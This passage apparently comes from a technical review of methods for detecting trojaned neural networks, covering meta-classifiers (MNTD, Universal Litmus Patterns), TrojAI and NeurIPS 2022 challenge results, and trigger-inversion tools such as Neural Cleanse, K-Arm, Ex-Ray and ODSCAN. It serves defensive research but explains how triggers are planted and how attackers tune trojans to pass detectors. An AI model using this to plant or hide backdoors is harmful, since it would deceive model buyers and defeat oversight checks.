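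Screening models with a classifier and running trigger inversion only on those it flags is sensible, but inversion never checks a trojaned model that passes the screen. The cut-off for flagging should therefore be low, which leaves more models for inversion to check. An attacker who knows about the screen can also adjust the weights to pass it, as the UCSD experiment showed. When inversion finds no trigger in a flagged model, the buyer can't tell whether the classifier flagged a clean model or the search assumed the wrong kind of trigger.

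## Classifiers trained on model responses

A detector can also describe a model by its responses to chosen inputs. The developer runs every labelled model on the same inputs, records the output scores or gradients, and trains a meta-classifier on these records instead of the weights. This avoids the problem with the order of hidden units, because that order doesn't affect a network's outputs. A detector that uses only outputs doesn't need the weights, so a buyer could use it on a model that the vendor offers only as an online service.

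The hard part is choosing inputs that reveal a trojan when its trigger is unknown. The two best-known methods learn these inputs and the classifier together from labelled models.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They assumed a defender who can query the suspect model and has a small clean dataset for the same task, but has no labelled models. The defender trains some, which Xu and colleagues call shadow models:

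1. Train 2,048 clean shadow models on the small dataset, each from different random starting weights.
2. Train 2,048 trojaned shadow models, each with its own random trigger, target and share of poisoned data.
3. Create ten random inputs, called queries. Run each shadow model on all ten and join its outputs into one list. With ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
4. Feed each list to a small two-layer neural network, the meta-classifier, which outputs a score for "trojaned".
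5. Compute the cross-entropy loss, then adjust both the meta-classifier and the queries to reduce it. Repeat many times.
6. Run the suspect model on the finished queries and feed its outputs to the meta-classifier.

In step 2, the trigger changes an input **x** into

**x**′ = (1 − **m**)·**x** + **m**·[(1 − α)**t** + α**x**],

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask **m** is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, **t** is the pattern, and α is its transparency. With α = 0 and a small mask, the formula pastes a solid patch onto the image. With α = 0.8 and a mask of 1 everywhere, it blends a faint pattern into the whole image, so that a pixel of brightness 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Drawing **m**, **t**, α and the target at random gives the meta-classifier a wide range of trojans to learn from.

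Step 5 solves

minimise over *X* and θ: Σᵢ *L*(META(*fᵢ*(**x**₁), …, *fᵢ*(**x**ₖ); θ), *bᵢ*),

where *X* is the set of *k* queries, θ the meta-classifier's weights, *fᵢ* the *i*th shadow model and *bᵢ* its label. The gradient passes from the loss back through the meta-classifier and the shadow model to the pixels of each query. This requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has, but only the outputs of the suspect model. Words can't be adjusted in small steps like pixels, so for text classifiers Xu and colleagues fed the queries in at the embedding layer, where the model represents words as lists of numbers. That takes more access than an online service would normally give.

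The shadow models can be much less accurate than the model being tested. Xu and colleagues trained them on 2% of the original training data and the attacker's models on 50%. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models. MNTD still had an average AUC of 0.97 over nine combinations of dataset and attack, covering images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. Its lowest score was 0.89, on the reviews. It scored 0.92 on CIFAR-10 networks with patch triggers, compared with 0.54 for Neural Cleanse, an early trigger-inversion tool.

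The trojaned shadow models were essential. A version trained only to recognise clean models scored 0.62 on digit classifiers with patch triggers, and did no better than guessing on two of the nine combinations.

For digit classifiers, MNTD took about 14 hours to prepare on one graphics card and then 2.6 milliseconds to check each model. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation and took 57 seconds per model. At those speeds, MNTD saves time only when there are more than about 860 models of the same kind to check, although Xu and colleagues also got good results with far fewer shadow models.

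MNTD did well on several attacks that were missing from its training set. Its AUC was at least 0.98 when the trigger moved every class to the next one instead of to a single target, and at least 0.89 on trigger shapes much larger than the training patches. It did less well on unfamiliar architectures. Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on dog-versus-cat models with five architectures and tested it on models with a sixth, repeating this for each of the six. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, with only 32 test models each time.

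### Universal Litmus Patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) learns its queries in nearly the same way. It uses a simpler, linear classifier and penalises differences between neighbouring pixels to keep the queries smooth. It also switches off random parts of the labelled models during training, which is meant to make the queries work on a wider range of networks.

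Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks for most of their datasets, with different triggers for the training and test networks. They compared their patterns with random images fed to the same kind of classifier, which shows how much the optimisation contributes:

| Networks | AUC, ten random images | AUC, one litmus pattern | AUC, ten litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
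| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB, VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Classifiers trained on responses to random images did little better than guessing, except on handwritten digits. Trojans change a network's outputs on inputs without the trigger, but mostly on inputs that must be found by searching.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collection of possible triggers, so a trojaned network is likely to react to some part of it. If so, detection should get worse as the attacker's triggers become less like the training ones. Consistent with this, five patterns trained on networks with 7 × 7 triggers had an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5 × 5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, the AUC was 0.88 to 0.96.

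Both methods fail if the attacker has the queries and the classifier. The attacker can then add the detector's score to the training loss and train a trojaned network that passes, with almost no loss of accuracy in Xu and colleagues' tests. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues give the meta-classifier random weights, keep them secret, and tune only the queries. Drawing new weights takes little compute because the defender can reuse the shadow models. This defense had an average AUC of 0.89, with a range of 0.76 to 0.97, against an attacker who trained a trojaned model to pass a substitute detector of the same design.

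### The 2022 detection track

The organisers of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge used MNTD as one of three baselines. The other two were Neural Cleanse and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to look for ones that a trigger might control. Mazeika and colleagues report these test scores:

| Entry | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exness (first) | 0.9998 |
| QCRI (second) | 0.9996 |
| HRI (third) | 0.995 |
| Neural Cleanse baseline | 0.737 |
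| MNTD baseline | 0.634 |
| ABS baseline | 0.629 |

The test set had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. Exness rated the clean network more likely to be trojaned in about 50 of these pairs, and MNTD did so in about 91,500.

The winning team, from the trading company Exness, relied heavily on weights. Much like ICSI in TrojAI, it computed simple summary statistics for each layer's parameters, joined them into one list per network, and trained simple regression models to predict the label. Mazeika and colleagues say this worked well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, but they don't say how Exness handled the fourth group, vision transformers trained on traffic signs.

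Exness also used trigger inversion, as did HRI, and most winning entries used different methods for different datasets and architectures. The 0.9998 score therefore did not come from layer statistics alone. In Exness' interview *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), a team member describes three separate solutions. The team found the first early and added the others when rivals caught up, the last near the deadline. The organisers' report doesn't describe QCRI's detector. It mentions only the queries used by the MNTD baseline and earlier published methods, so there is no evidence that learned queries contributed to any of the top scores.

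The small training set is probably not the main reason MNTD fell from an average of 0.97 in its own paper to 0.634. The challenge supplied 250 labelled networks for each dataset and banned training more trojaned networks, so entrants could not add shadow models. But Xu and colleagues had good results with 256 shadow models on two of the same datasets.

The trojans themselves are a more likely cause. Mazeika and colleagues made each trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one, with penalties for differing from clean networks. They also trained it to behave normally on incorrect triggers. In the evasive trojans track, which used digit classifiers, the best of three baseline detectors had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary trojans and 0.74 on trojans made with the organisers' method. MNTD did no better than chance against the winning entries in that track, even though the evaluation server trained it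 on the trojans it had to detect.

A network that ignores incorrect triggers is hard to catch with queries because there are too many possible triggers to try. A 5 × 5 patch of black and white pixels can have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, patterns. Each query shows only one pattern at any given position in the image, so ten queries show only ten patterns there. Queries can work on ordinary trojaned networks because these also react to patterns that resemble the trigger. Training against incorrect triggers removes much of that reaction, but the winners could evidently still detect these networks from their weights.

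### Gradients on clean inputs

MNTD joins a network's outputs into a list of fixed length, with each class in a fixed place. It was not designed for sets of networks like TrojAI's street-sign classifiers of September 2022, which had different numbers of classes, and where class 3 in one network could be a different sign from class 3 in another. SRI International, which had built order-independent classifiers for weights, used the same approach for responses.

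Its detector for game-playing agents needs no trigger. The agents moved through a simulated world containing lava. At each step, an agent computes a score for every possible action and a value, which estimates how good its situation is. SRI measured how much each of these outputs would change if each input number changed slightly. The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian:

*Jᵢⱼ* = ∂outputᵢ / ∂inputⱼ.

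In an example from Reese and colleagues, seeing lava makes a clean agent less likely to take certain actions but has no such effect on a trojaned agent. The attacker trained the trojaned agent to walk into lava when the trigger appears, and this seems to have weakened its avoidance of lava in general.

SRI computed Jacobians for a set of ordinary states and added the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how undecided the agent is. It fed these to DeepSets, a type of network that ignores the order of its inputs:

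score = ρ(φ(**s**₁) + φ(**s**₂) + … + φ(**s**ₙ)).

Here **s**ᵢ holds the measurements for one state, φ is a network applied to each state, and ρ is a second network that turns the sum into a score. The score doesn't depend on the order of the states because numbers can be added in any order.

This detector had an AUC of 0.99 in the July 2023 round, where weight classifiers did just as well. In August it scored 0.98 on new environments without retuning, ahead of ICSI's weight statistics at 0.95 and linear weight classification at 0.89. Reese and colleagues say the good results depended on sampling enough clean states over long episodes, and suggest using trigger inversion to find more states in which the agent is close to failing.

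Boston University's team used gradients to detect trojaned PDF malware detectors. It computed an attribution for every input feature, meaning an estimate of how much that feature contributed to the model's decision. The simplest version multiplies the feature's value by the gradient of the loss:

attribution = **x** · ∇ₓ*L*(*y*, *f*(**x**)).

The team then trained a classifier on the attributions from labelled clean and trojaned models. They reasoned that a trojaned model gives unusual importance to the features that make up its trigger.

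Plain gradients can miss an important feature. Suppose the loss rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and is flat after that. At a value of 3 the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero too, although the loss would be lower without the feature. Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input **x**′ to **x**:

IG = (**x** − **x**′) ∫₀¹ ∇ₓ*L*(*y*, *f*(**x**′ + *a*(**x** − **x**′))) d*a*.

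With a baseline of 0 and a slope of 1 on the rising part, the average gradient in the example is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. With a baseline of 2, the whole line lies on the flat part, so the attribution is zero again. Reese and colleagues list this dependence on the baseline as a main weakness of the method.

Attribution-based detection had an AUC of up to 0.99 in the PDF round. ICSI's weight statistics did equally well without needing any PDF files. Reese and colleagues warn that the attribution method may not suit object detection or image segmentation, where triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

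### Reactions to trial triggers

Other SRI detectors fed the models inputs containing trial triggers. The detectors didn't have the real trigger, so the trial triggers might not activate the trojan.

One version measured weight gradients, which show how the loss on an input would change if each weight changed slightly. SRI summarised them as 100-bin histograms, as it had done with the weights, and used a network that ignored the order of the layers and inputs. In two rounds, using gradients instead of weights raised the AUC substantially, from 0.68 to 0.90 on the September 2022 image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF malware detectors. Linear weight classification still did better on the image classifiers.

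The gradient version scored 0.51 on the February 2023 object detectors. Reese and colleagues suggest that the trial triggers may not have activated the trojans, or that the round's varied triggers affected the gradients inconsistently.

For that round SRI turned to misclassification tables, which count how often a model labels objects of one class as another. If adding a trial trigger made a detector label 40% of its bicycles as buses but hardly affected other classes, the entry in the bicycle row and bus column would stand out. That entry's position differs between models, so the classifier has to ignore the order of the classes. Any reordering must apply to rows and columns together, though, to keep the correct answers on the diagonal.

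The tables gave an AUC of 0.76 and a cross-entropy loss of 0.59, while the gradients gave an AUC of 0.51 and a loss of 0.76. If both versions used similar trial triggers, the gradient version's failure can't be explained only by the triggers having no effect, because the tables showed some reaction. A shift from one class to another is also close to what the attacker wanted, whereas a histogram of gradients mixes that shift with everything else the model does. But the tables' AUC was only about as good as the 0.75 ICSI got from weights, and well below the 0.93 of the best trigger-inversion entry.

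TABDet, a detector for text models, works on models whose outputs have different shapes. A sentiment classifier gives one set of scores per text, a named-entity recogniser gives one set per word, and a question-answering model scores words as possible starts and ends of the answer. TABDet runs each model on triggered texts, takes the scores from the final layer, and reduces them to a common format by quantile pooling. In its simplest form, quantile pooling sorts the scores and keeps the values at fixed ranks. For example, keeping the minimum, median and maximum reduces 2, 9, 4, 7 and 5 to 2, 5 and 9, and would also reduce a list of 500 scores to three numbers.

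Pooling the scores lets a single classifier learn from all three tasks at once. This is useful when there are few labelled models for each task, as in TrojAI's Round 9. Reese and colleagues report that TABDet outperformed detectors built for one task. However, pooling discards which word or class each score belonged to, so it could hide a trojan that changes one answer without changing the overall spread of scores.

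### Data and access requirements

All of these detectors learn from labelled models, but they differ in what else they need:

| Detector | Inputs | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD | Learned queries, plus a small clean dataset for training shadow models | Outputs (embedding layer for text) |
| Universal Litmus Patterns | Learned images | Outputs |
| Jacobians of game-playing agents | Clean states | Gradients |
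| Attributions for malware detectors | Clean inputs, and a baseline for integrated gradients | Gradients |
| Weight gradients | Inputs with trial triggers | Weights and gradients |
| Misclassification tables | Labelled images with trial triggers | Outputs |
| TABDet | Texts with trial triggers | Outputs |

MNTD has the most practical solution to the shortage of labelled models, because the defender can train weak ones on little data. This is feasible for a digit classifier that takes 12 seconds to train. For a language model with billions of parameters, training even 256 shadow models would take a lot of compute, and the defender would still have to guess what kinds of trigger to plant in them.

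Detectors that use learned queries or trial triggers fail when none of their inputs is close enough to the real trigger to cause a reaction. If a trojaned model and a clean one give the same outputs on every query, no classifier can use those outputs to tell them apart, however many labelled models it was trained on. Adding queries helps only if they cover patterns the earlier ones missed. Detectors that use gradients on clean inputs don't need a near match, but they work only if planting the trojan also changed how the model handles ordinary inputs, as it apparently did in the game-playing agents.

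## Trigger inversion in image classifiers and object detectors

Trigger inversion starts with a few clean images and uses gradients to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign them all to the same wrong class. If a very small pattern works, the model probably contains a trojan. The method doesn't need labelled models.

### Neural Cleanse

Most competition methods extend *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which treats a trigger as a shortcut to a class. For example, a trojaned model might classify any image as class 7 once a white square of 16 pixels is added. A pattern that does the same for a class without a trojan usually has to cover many more pixels, because it must outweigh what is actually in each image.

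A candidate trigger consists of a pattern **Δ** and a mask **m**, like the triggers in MNTD's shadow models. Without the transparency setting, adding it to an image **x** gives

**x**′ = (1 − **m**)·**x** + **m**·**Δ**.

To test whether class *t* is the target of a trojan, Neural Cleanse solves

minimise over **m** and **Δ**: Σ *L*(*t*, *f*(**x**′)) + λ‖**m**‖₁,

where the sum runs over the clean images, *f* is the network, *L* is the cross-entropy loss, and ‖**m**‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values. The first term pushes the images towards class *t*, and the second shrinks the mask. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class *t*. Real triggers usually have masks of only zeros and ones, but the search allows values in between so that it can move in small steps.

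The search runs once for each class, so a digit classifier produces ten masks. Suppose their sizes are 100, 96, 104, 98, 102, 99, 101, 97, 103 and 25. The anomaly score of each class comes from the median absolute deviation:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Find each size's distance from the median. These distances are 0.5, 3.5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 74.5.
3. Take the median of the distances, which is 2.5, and multiply it by 1.4826. The result, about 3.7, is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
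4. Divide each distance by 3.7.

Neural Cleanse marks a class as a target if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. The last class scores about 20, and no other class scores more than 1.3.

The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier distorts both. Here they are 92.5 and 22.6, which would give the last class a score just under 3, the highest score any member of a set of ten can get this way.

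Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned networks that classified digits, traffic signs or faces. The highest score was above 3 in every trojaned network and below 2 in every clean counterpart. But in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 classes that were not targets, along with the real one.

Trigger inversion sometimes recovered a different trigger from the one planted. In four of the six networks, the recovered trigger roughly resembled the planted one and appeared in the same place. The other two networks came from an attack that designs its trigger to activate particular neurons. In one of these, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and lay elsewhere in the image, yet the recovered trigger still worked. A recovered trigger shows that a small pattern can control the model, but a defender who blocks that pattern may leave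 the attacker's own trigger working.

The outlier test also assumes that most classes are clean. Suppose five of the ten masks had a size of 25 and five had a size of 100. The median would be 62.5, every distance from it would be 37.5, and every class would get the same score of 0.67. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, which had 43 classes, the test became unreliable once more than eight classes had their own triggers, although the search still found all of those triggers.

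Large triggers can also escape detection by mask size. When the planted square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, about 19% of the area, its recovered mask was no smaller than those of the clean classes.

### K-Arm and the order of the search

TrojAI's early rounds were hard for Neural Cleanse because some triggers affected only one source class. A detector then has to search every ordered pair of source and target classes, as well as every target class on its own. With *N* classes, that is *N* + *N*(*N* − 1) = *N*² searches, or 529 for a network with 23 classes. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning one such network within 15 hours. That round allowed about ten minutes per model.

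The true target's mask is often still large after a few steps, so the shortcut of running every search briefly and continuing only those with the smallest masks was right on only 58% of models across the first four rounds.

K-Arm doesn't rule out a candidate permanently on early evidence. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate target or pair of classes is one machine:

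1. Screen the candidates using clean images. Keep a target if its output score ranks in the top 25% of classes on at least 65% of images. For a pair, require this on at least 90% of the source class's images.
2. Run two rounds of search on every remaining candidate. A round ends when the search finds a smaller mask that still works on at least 99% of the images, or when it has failed to do so after ten passes through them.
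3. Choose the next candidate. With probability 0.3 the choice is random, and otherwise K-Arm takes the candidate with the highest score.
4. Run another round on that candidate, update its score, and return to step 3 until a mask is small enough or the time runs out.
5. Call the model trojaned if the smallest mask is below 300 pixels.

The screening works because poisoned images contain the ordinary features of their original class as well as the trigger. The network therefore learns a weak link between those features and the target class, which raises the target class's score even on clean images.

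The score in step 3 rewards masks that are shrinking quickly and masks that are already small:

score = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size.

Suppose one candidate's mask has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000 pixels in 10 seconds, and another's has shrunk from 900 to 850 in the same time. The first scores 100 + 100 = 200 and the second scores 5 + 118 = 123, so K-Arm continues with the first, although its mask is still larger. As progress slows, the second term makes up most of the score, and K-Arm spends most of its time on the candidates with the smallest masks.

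Shen and colleagues measured what each part contributed on the training models of Rounds 2 to 4, leaving out those with colour-filter triggers. The averages were:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 32,000 |
| K-Arm without screening | 79% | 1,773 |
| K-Arm with screening | 78% | 138 |
| K-Arm with screening and a symmetry check | 89% | 278 |

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut overall scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, the tool that stimulates individual neurons. The better schedule and the screening each accounted for a large part of the saving. K-Arm was also more accurate than the exhaustive search. Shen and colleagues attribute this to Neural Cleanse searching clean classes just as thoroughly, since a thorough enough search finds small patterns there too.

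The fixed cut-off of 300 pixels avoids the full-length searches on clean classes that an outlier test would need for comparison. But the right cut-off depends on the models. Shen and colleagues used 350 pixels for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and examined the effect of the cut-off on 40 labelled TrojAI models. K-Arm doesn't train on labelled models, but it needs some for tuning.

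K-Arm's schedule also doesn't always identify the true target. In a sample of 100 trojaned models per round, the true target had the smallest mask in 60 to 70% of models after the two warm-up rounds and in about 90% at the end.

An attacker can also interfere with the screening. Shen and colleagues trained ten trojaned networks with a penalty on the target class's score for clean images. A strong penalty reduced the number K-Arm detected from ten to four, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images from 80% to 65.5%, which a buyer would probably notice.

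### Natural trojans as false alarms

The symmetry check in the last row of the table deals with natural trojans, which are small patterns that act as triggers on clean models although nobody planted them. In an example from *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a 25 × 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eye and beak made a clean bird classifier label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. The two classes look alike, so a few features are enough to change the prediction from one to the other.

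TrojAI's invented street signs were especially prone to this problem. One clean network from Round 2 had two classes of blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. ABS recovered a pattern resembling that symbol and reported a trojan. Liu and colleagues found natural trojans of this kind in up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training models.

A stricter size limit doesn't solve the problem, because the planted patches in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

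K-Arm searches for small patterns in both directions between a pair of classes. If a small pattern turns class A into class B only because the classes look alike, another small pattern should turn B into A. A planted trojan usually works in only one direction. K-Arm therefore divides the score for A to B by the score for B to A, and a high ratio suggests a trojan.

Ex-Ray examines the network's internal features instead. It checks whether a trigger recovered by another tool acts on the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. If so, it treats the trigger as natural.

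To find those features, Ex-Ray splits the network at a late hidden layer. Let *g*(**x**) be the values at that layer and *h* the rest of the network. For a source image **x**ₐ and a target image **x**ᵦ, Ex-Ray looks for a mask *M* over the neurons such that

*h*((1 − *M*)·*g*(**x**ₐ) + *M*·*g*(**x**ᵦ)) = target class,

*h*((1 − *M*)·*g*(**x**ᵦ) + *M*·*g*(**x**ₐ)) = source class.

Ex-Ray keeps the smallest mask for which swapping the values of the selected neurons also swaps the network's predictions. It requires the predictions to change in both directions because removing features of the source class can change a prediction even if no features of the target class have been added.

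Ex-Ray computes one mask, *M*₁, from clean images of the two classes, and another, *M*₂, from source images with and without the recovered trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β · min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose *M*₁ selects neurons 3, 5, 8 and 9. If *M*₂ selects neurons 3, 5 and 8, the overlap is the whole of the smaller mask and the trigger looks natural. If *M*₂ selects neurons 1, 2 and 5, the overlap is only a third, and with β at a half, say, Ex-Ray would call the trigger planted. Because the masks can differ by chance, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask can do the other's job.

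On models with patch triggers, adding Ex-Ray to ABS had these effects:

| TrojAI round | Trojaned models caught, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |

ABS raised the most false alarms in Round 4, where the organisers supplied 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20. With fewer images, it is easier to find a pattern that works on all of them, even if the model has no trojan.

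Ex-Ray removes most false alarms but also discards some real triggers. In Round 2, it cut the share of clean models flagged from 39% to 3%, but it also cut the share of trojaned models caught from 92% to 72%. This tradeoff improved contest scores. On the Round 4 leaderboard, adding Ex-Ray raised ABS's AUC from 0.55 to 0.90 and cut its cross-entropy loss from 0.89 to 0.32. A buyer whom a missed trojan would seriously harm might still want to see the triggers Ex-Ray discarded. An attacker who knew about the test could also choose a trigger that looks like part of the target class to evade it.

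Researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities developed both tools. By early 2021, K-Arm led the leaderboards of Rounds 1 and 3, and ABS with Ex-Ray led those of Rounds 2 and 4. K-Arm would have missed the required loss without its symmetry check, so recognising natural trojans mattered at least as much to these results as finding triggers quickly.

### Compact and varied triggers

SRI International took a different approach to false alarms. It recovered several triggers from each model and trained a classifier to judge them. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection*, describe this method, TopoTrigger, which doesn't search each class separately. It looks for any pattern that moves an image out of its correct class, by minimising

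*L*_flip + λ₁*L*_div + λ₂*L*_topo + *R*(**m**).

*L*_flip is the network's score for the correct class, and *R* penalises large masks. Minimising *L*_flip avoids searching every class or pair of classes, but the network may assign the image to the most similar class instead of the attacker's target. TopoTrigger therefore repeats the search several times. The diversity term *L*_div is minus the sum of the distances between the current trigger and the earlier ones, which pushes each new search towards a different trigger.

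The compactness term, *L*_topo, discourages scattered pixels. Many attackers use a single patch, but a search without this term often produces specks all over the image. Hu and colleagues use persistent homology, a branch of mathematics that measures how prominent each separate piece of the mask is. Simply counting the pieces wouldn't help a gradient search, because the count changes in whole-number jumps.

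Consider a row of five pixels with mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4, and a threshold that falls gradually from 1 to 0. At 0.9 the first pixel appears, and at 0.7 the third appears as a separate piece. They join when the threshold reaches 0.2 and the pixel between them appears. The second piece has therefore lasted for 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The fifth pixel appears at 0.4 and joins the others at 0.1, so it lasts for 0.3. TopoTrigger leaves the most prominent piece alone and adds up the squares of the others:

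*L*_topo = 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34.

The search can reduce the number of pieces in the mask by fading out the smaller ones or filling in the gaps between them. Both make the mask more like a single patch without restricting its shape or position.

TopoTrigger then describes the recovered triggers by their geometry, colour, topology and effect on the network's activations. A small neural network trained on labelled models uses these descriptions to classify the model as trojaned or clean. This loses one advantage of trigger inversion, because the defender again needs labelled models. But the classifier can learn what natural triggers look like for a given family of models, so nobody has to choose a size cut-off. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

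Their results for trigger inversion in the first four image rounds show how much depends on the details. The table gives each team's AUC, with its cross-entropy loss in brackets:

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University Bloomington |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | 0.91 (0.30) | – | – |
| 2, August 2020 | 0.91 (0.34) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.71 (6.19) |
| 3, December 2020 | 0.92 (0.32) | 0.91 (0.37) | 0.65 (1.54) |
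| 4, February 2021 | 0.90 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.34) | 0.61 (1.35) |

Purdue's scores varied little, while Indiana's entries in the same rounds were only moderately better than guessing. Indiana's loss of 6.19 is about nine times what a detector would get by assigning every model a probability of 0.5. Searching for triggers was not enough by itself to do well.

Trigger inversion was not always the best choice for image classifiers either. In the September 2022 round, SRI's inversion entry had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for linear weight classification.

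### ODSCAN and object detectors

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each and names its class. This gives an attacker more options than an image classifier does. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes trojans that make a detector misclassify an object, overlook it, report an object that isn't there, or draw its box in the wrong place.

Inversion is harder for object detectors than for image classifiers because detectors have many more outputs. SSD, a common detector, produces 8,732 candidate boxes for every 300 × 300 image. It then discards those with a confidence below 0.05 and those that largely overlap a more confident box of the same class. About eight boxes remain in a typical image. A search that uses only these final boxes gets little guidance, because a discarded box can come closer to being kept without changing the output.

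Cheng and colleagues' tool works directly on the candidate boxes and treats "background" as one more class. If a trigger makes a car disappear, the car's box has changed from "car" to "background". If a trigger appears to move the car's box to the right, the original box has become "background" and a previously hidden box beside it has become "car". This makes all four kinds of attack misclassifications of particular boxes, so one search procedure can cover them.

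The first of ODSCAN's three stages reduces the number of class pairs to search, since a detector with 80 classes has 6,320 ordered pairs and searching them all would take far too long. It uses a few clean images to select the pairs most likely to be involved in an attack, based on differences in behaviour caused by poisoned training. Like K-Arm's screening, this saves time but risks never searching the right pair.

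The second stage searches for a trigger for each selected pair:

1. Choose an object of the source class and place a trial trigger near it. A trigger far from an object rarely has a consistent effect on it, so ODSCAN doesn't search the rest of the image.
2. For a few steps, optimise the trigger to push all candidate boxes towards the target class.
3. Check the target-class confidence of each box and keep the boxes that stand out.
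4. Continue the optimisation on those boxes, and repeat the selection as the trigger improves.

This dynamic box selection is similar to K-Arm's schedule. Because the hidden box the attack will use is unknown in advance, ODSCAN starts with all of the hidden boxes and then concentrates on those that respond.

The search also restricts the trigger's shape. An attacker can train a detector to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger, and the search must then recover the trigger quite precisely. ODSCAN describes the trigger's outline as a polygon, using a function that lets gradients adjust the shape. The search can try many polygons but can't produce scattered pixels or cover the whole image. This suits object detectors because attackers usually want triggers they can attach to physical objects.

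ODSCAN's third stage tests whether a recovered trigger is evidence of a trojan. Success rate alone is a poor guide because some patches fool clean detectors more than 50% of the time, while an imperfectly recovered trigger in a trojaned detector may succeed only 50 to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the confidence of the boxes that the trigger changes. It classifies the model as trojaned if at least one trigger passes on both measures.

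Cheng and colleagues tested ODSCAN on 594 TrojAI object detectors (304 clean, 290 trojaned). It averaged 0.94 accuracy, compared with 0.61 for six adapted image-classifier tools. Those tools were not designed for object detectors, so the gap is better evidence of how much adapting to object detection matters than of how ODSCAN compares with strong rivals. There were few strong rivals to test, and *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) also cites only a few earlier attempts to detect trojans in object detectors.

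The TrojAI leaderboard is a better comparison because other teams had built their entries for the same models. In Round 13, ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next entry, and took about seven minutes per model. In Round 10, it scored 0.951 and came second to a customised version from the same group, although linear weight classification did equally well in that round.

### Target labels and trigger locations at NeurIPS 2022

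The analysis tracks of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge tested what trigger inversion can reveal about a model already known to be trojaned. Mazeika and colleagues give these scores:

| Entry | Target label, accuracy | Trigger location, intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 28.1% |
| Exness | 95.5% | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse baseline | 55.7% | 6.6% |
| ABS baseline | 41.6% | not used |
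| MNTD baseline | 28.6% | 5.5% |

PurdueRutgers combined parts of K-Arm with parts of PixelBackdoor, another trigger-inversion tool. HRI and Exness relied on trigger inversion only in part.

Random guessing would name the right target for about 6% of the networks, so even the baselines did better than chance. Neural Cleanse was the best of them, which makes sense because it already produces one mask for each possible target. The track also suited trigger inversion because every trigger worked on images of all classes, so entrants didn't have to search pairs of source and target classes. Natural trojans also mattered less because every network had a planted one.

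The location scores look much worse, but intersection over union is a harsh measure for small patches. If the planted trigger is a 6 × 6 square and the search recovers a 3 × 3 square inside it, the target label and position are right, but the score is 9/36, or 25%. If both squares are 5 × 5 and the recovered one is two pixels too far right and two too far down, the score is 9/41, or 22%.

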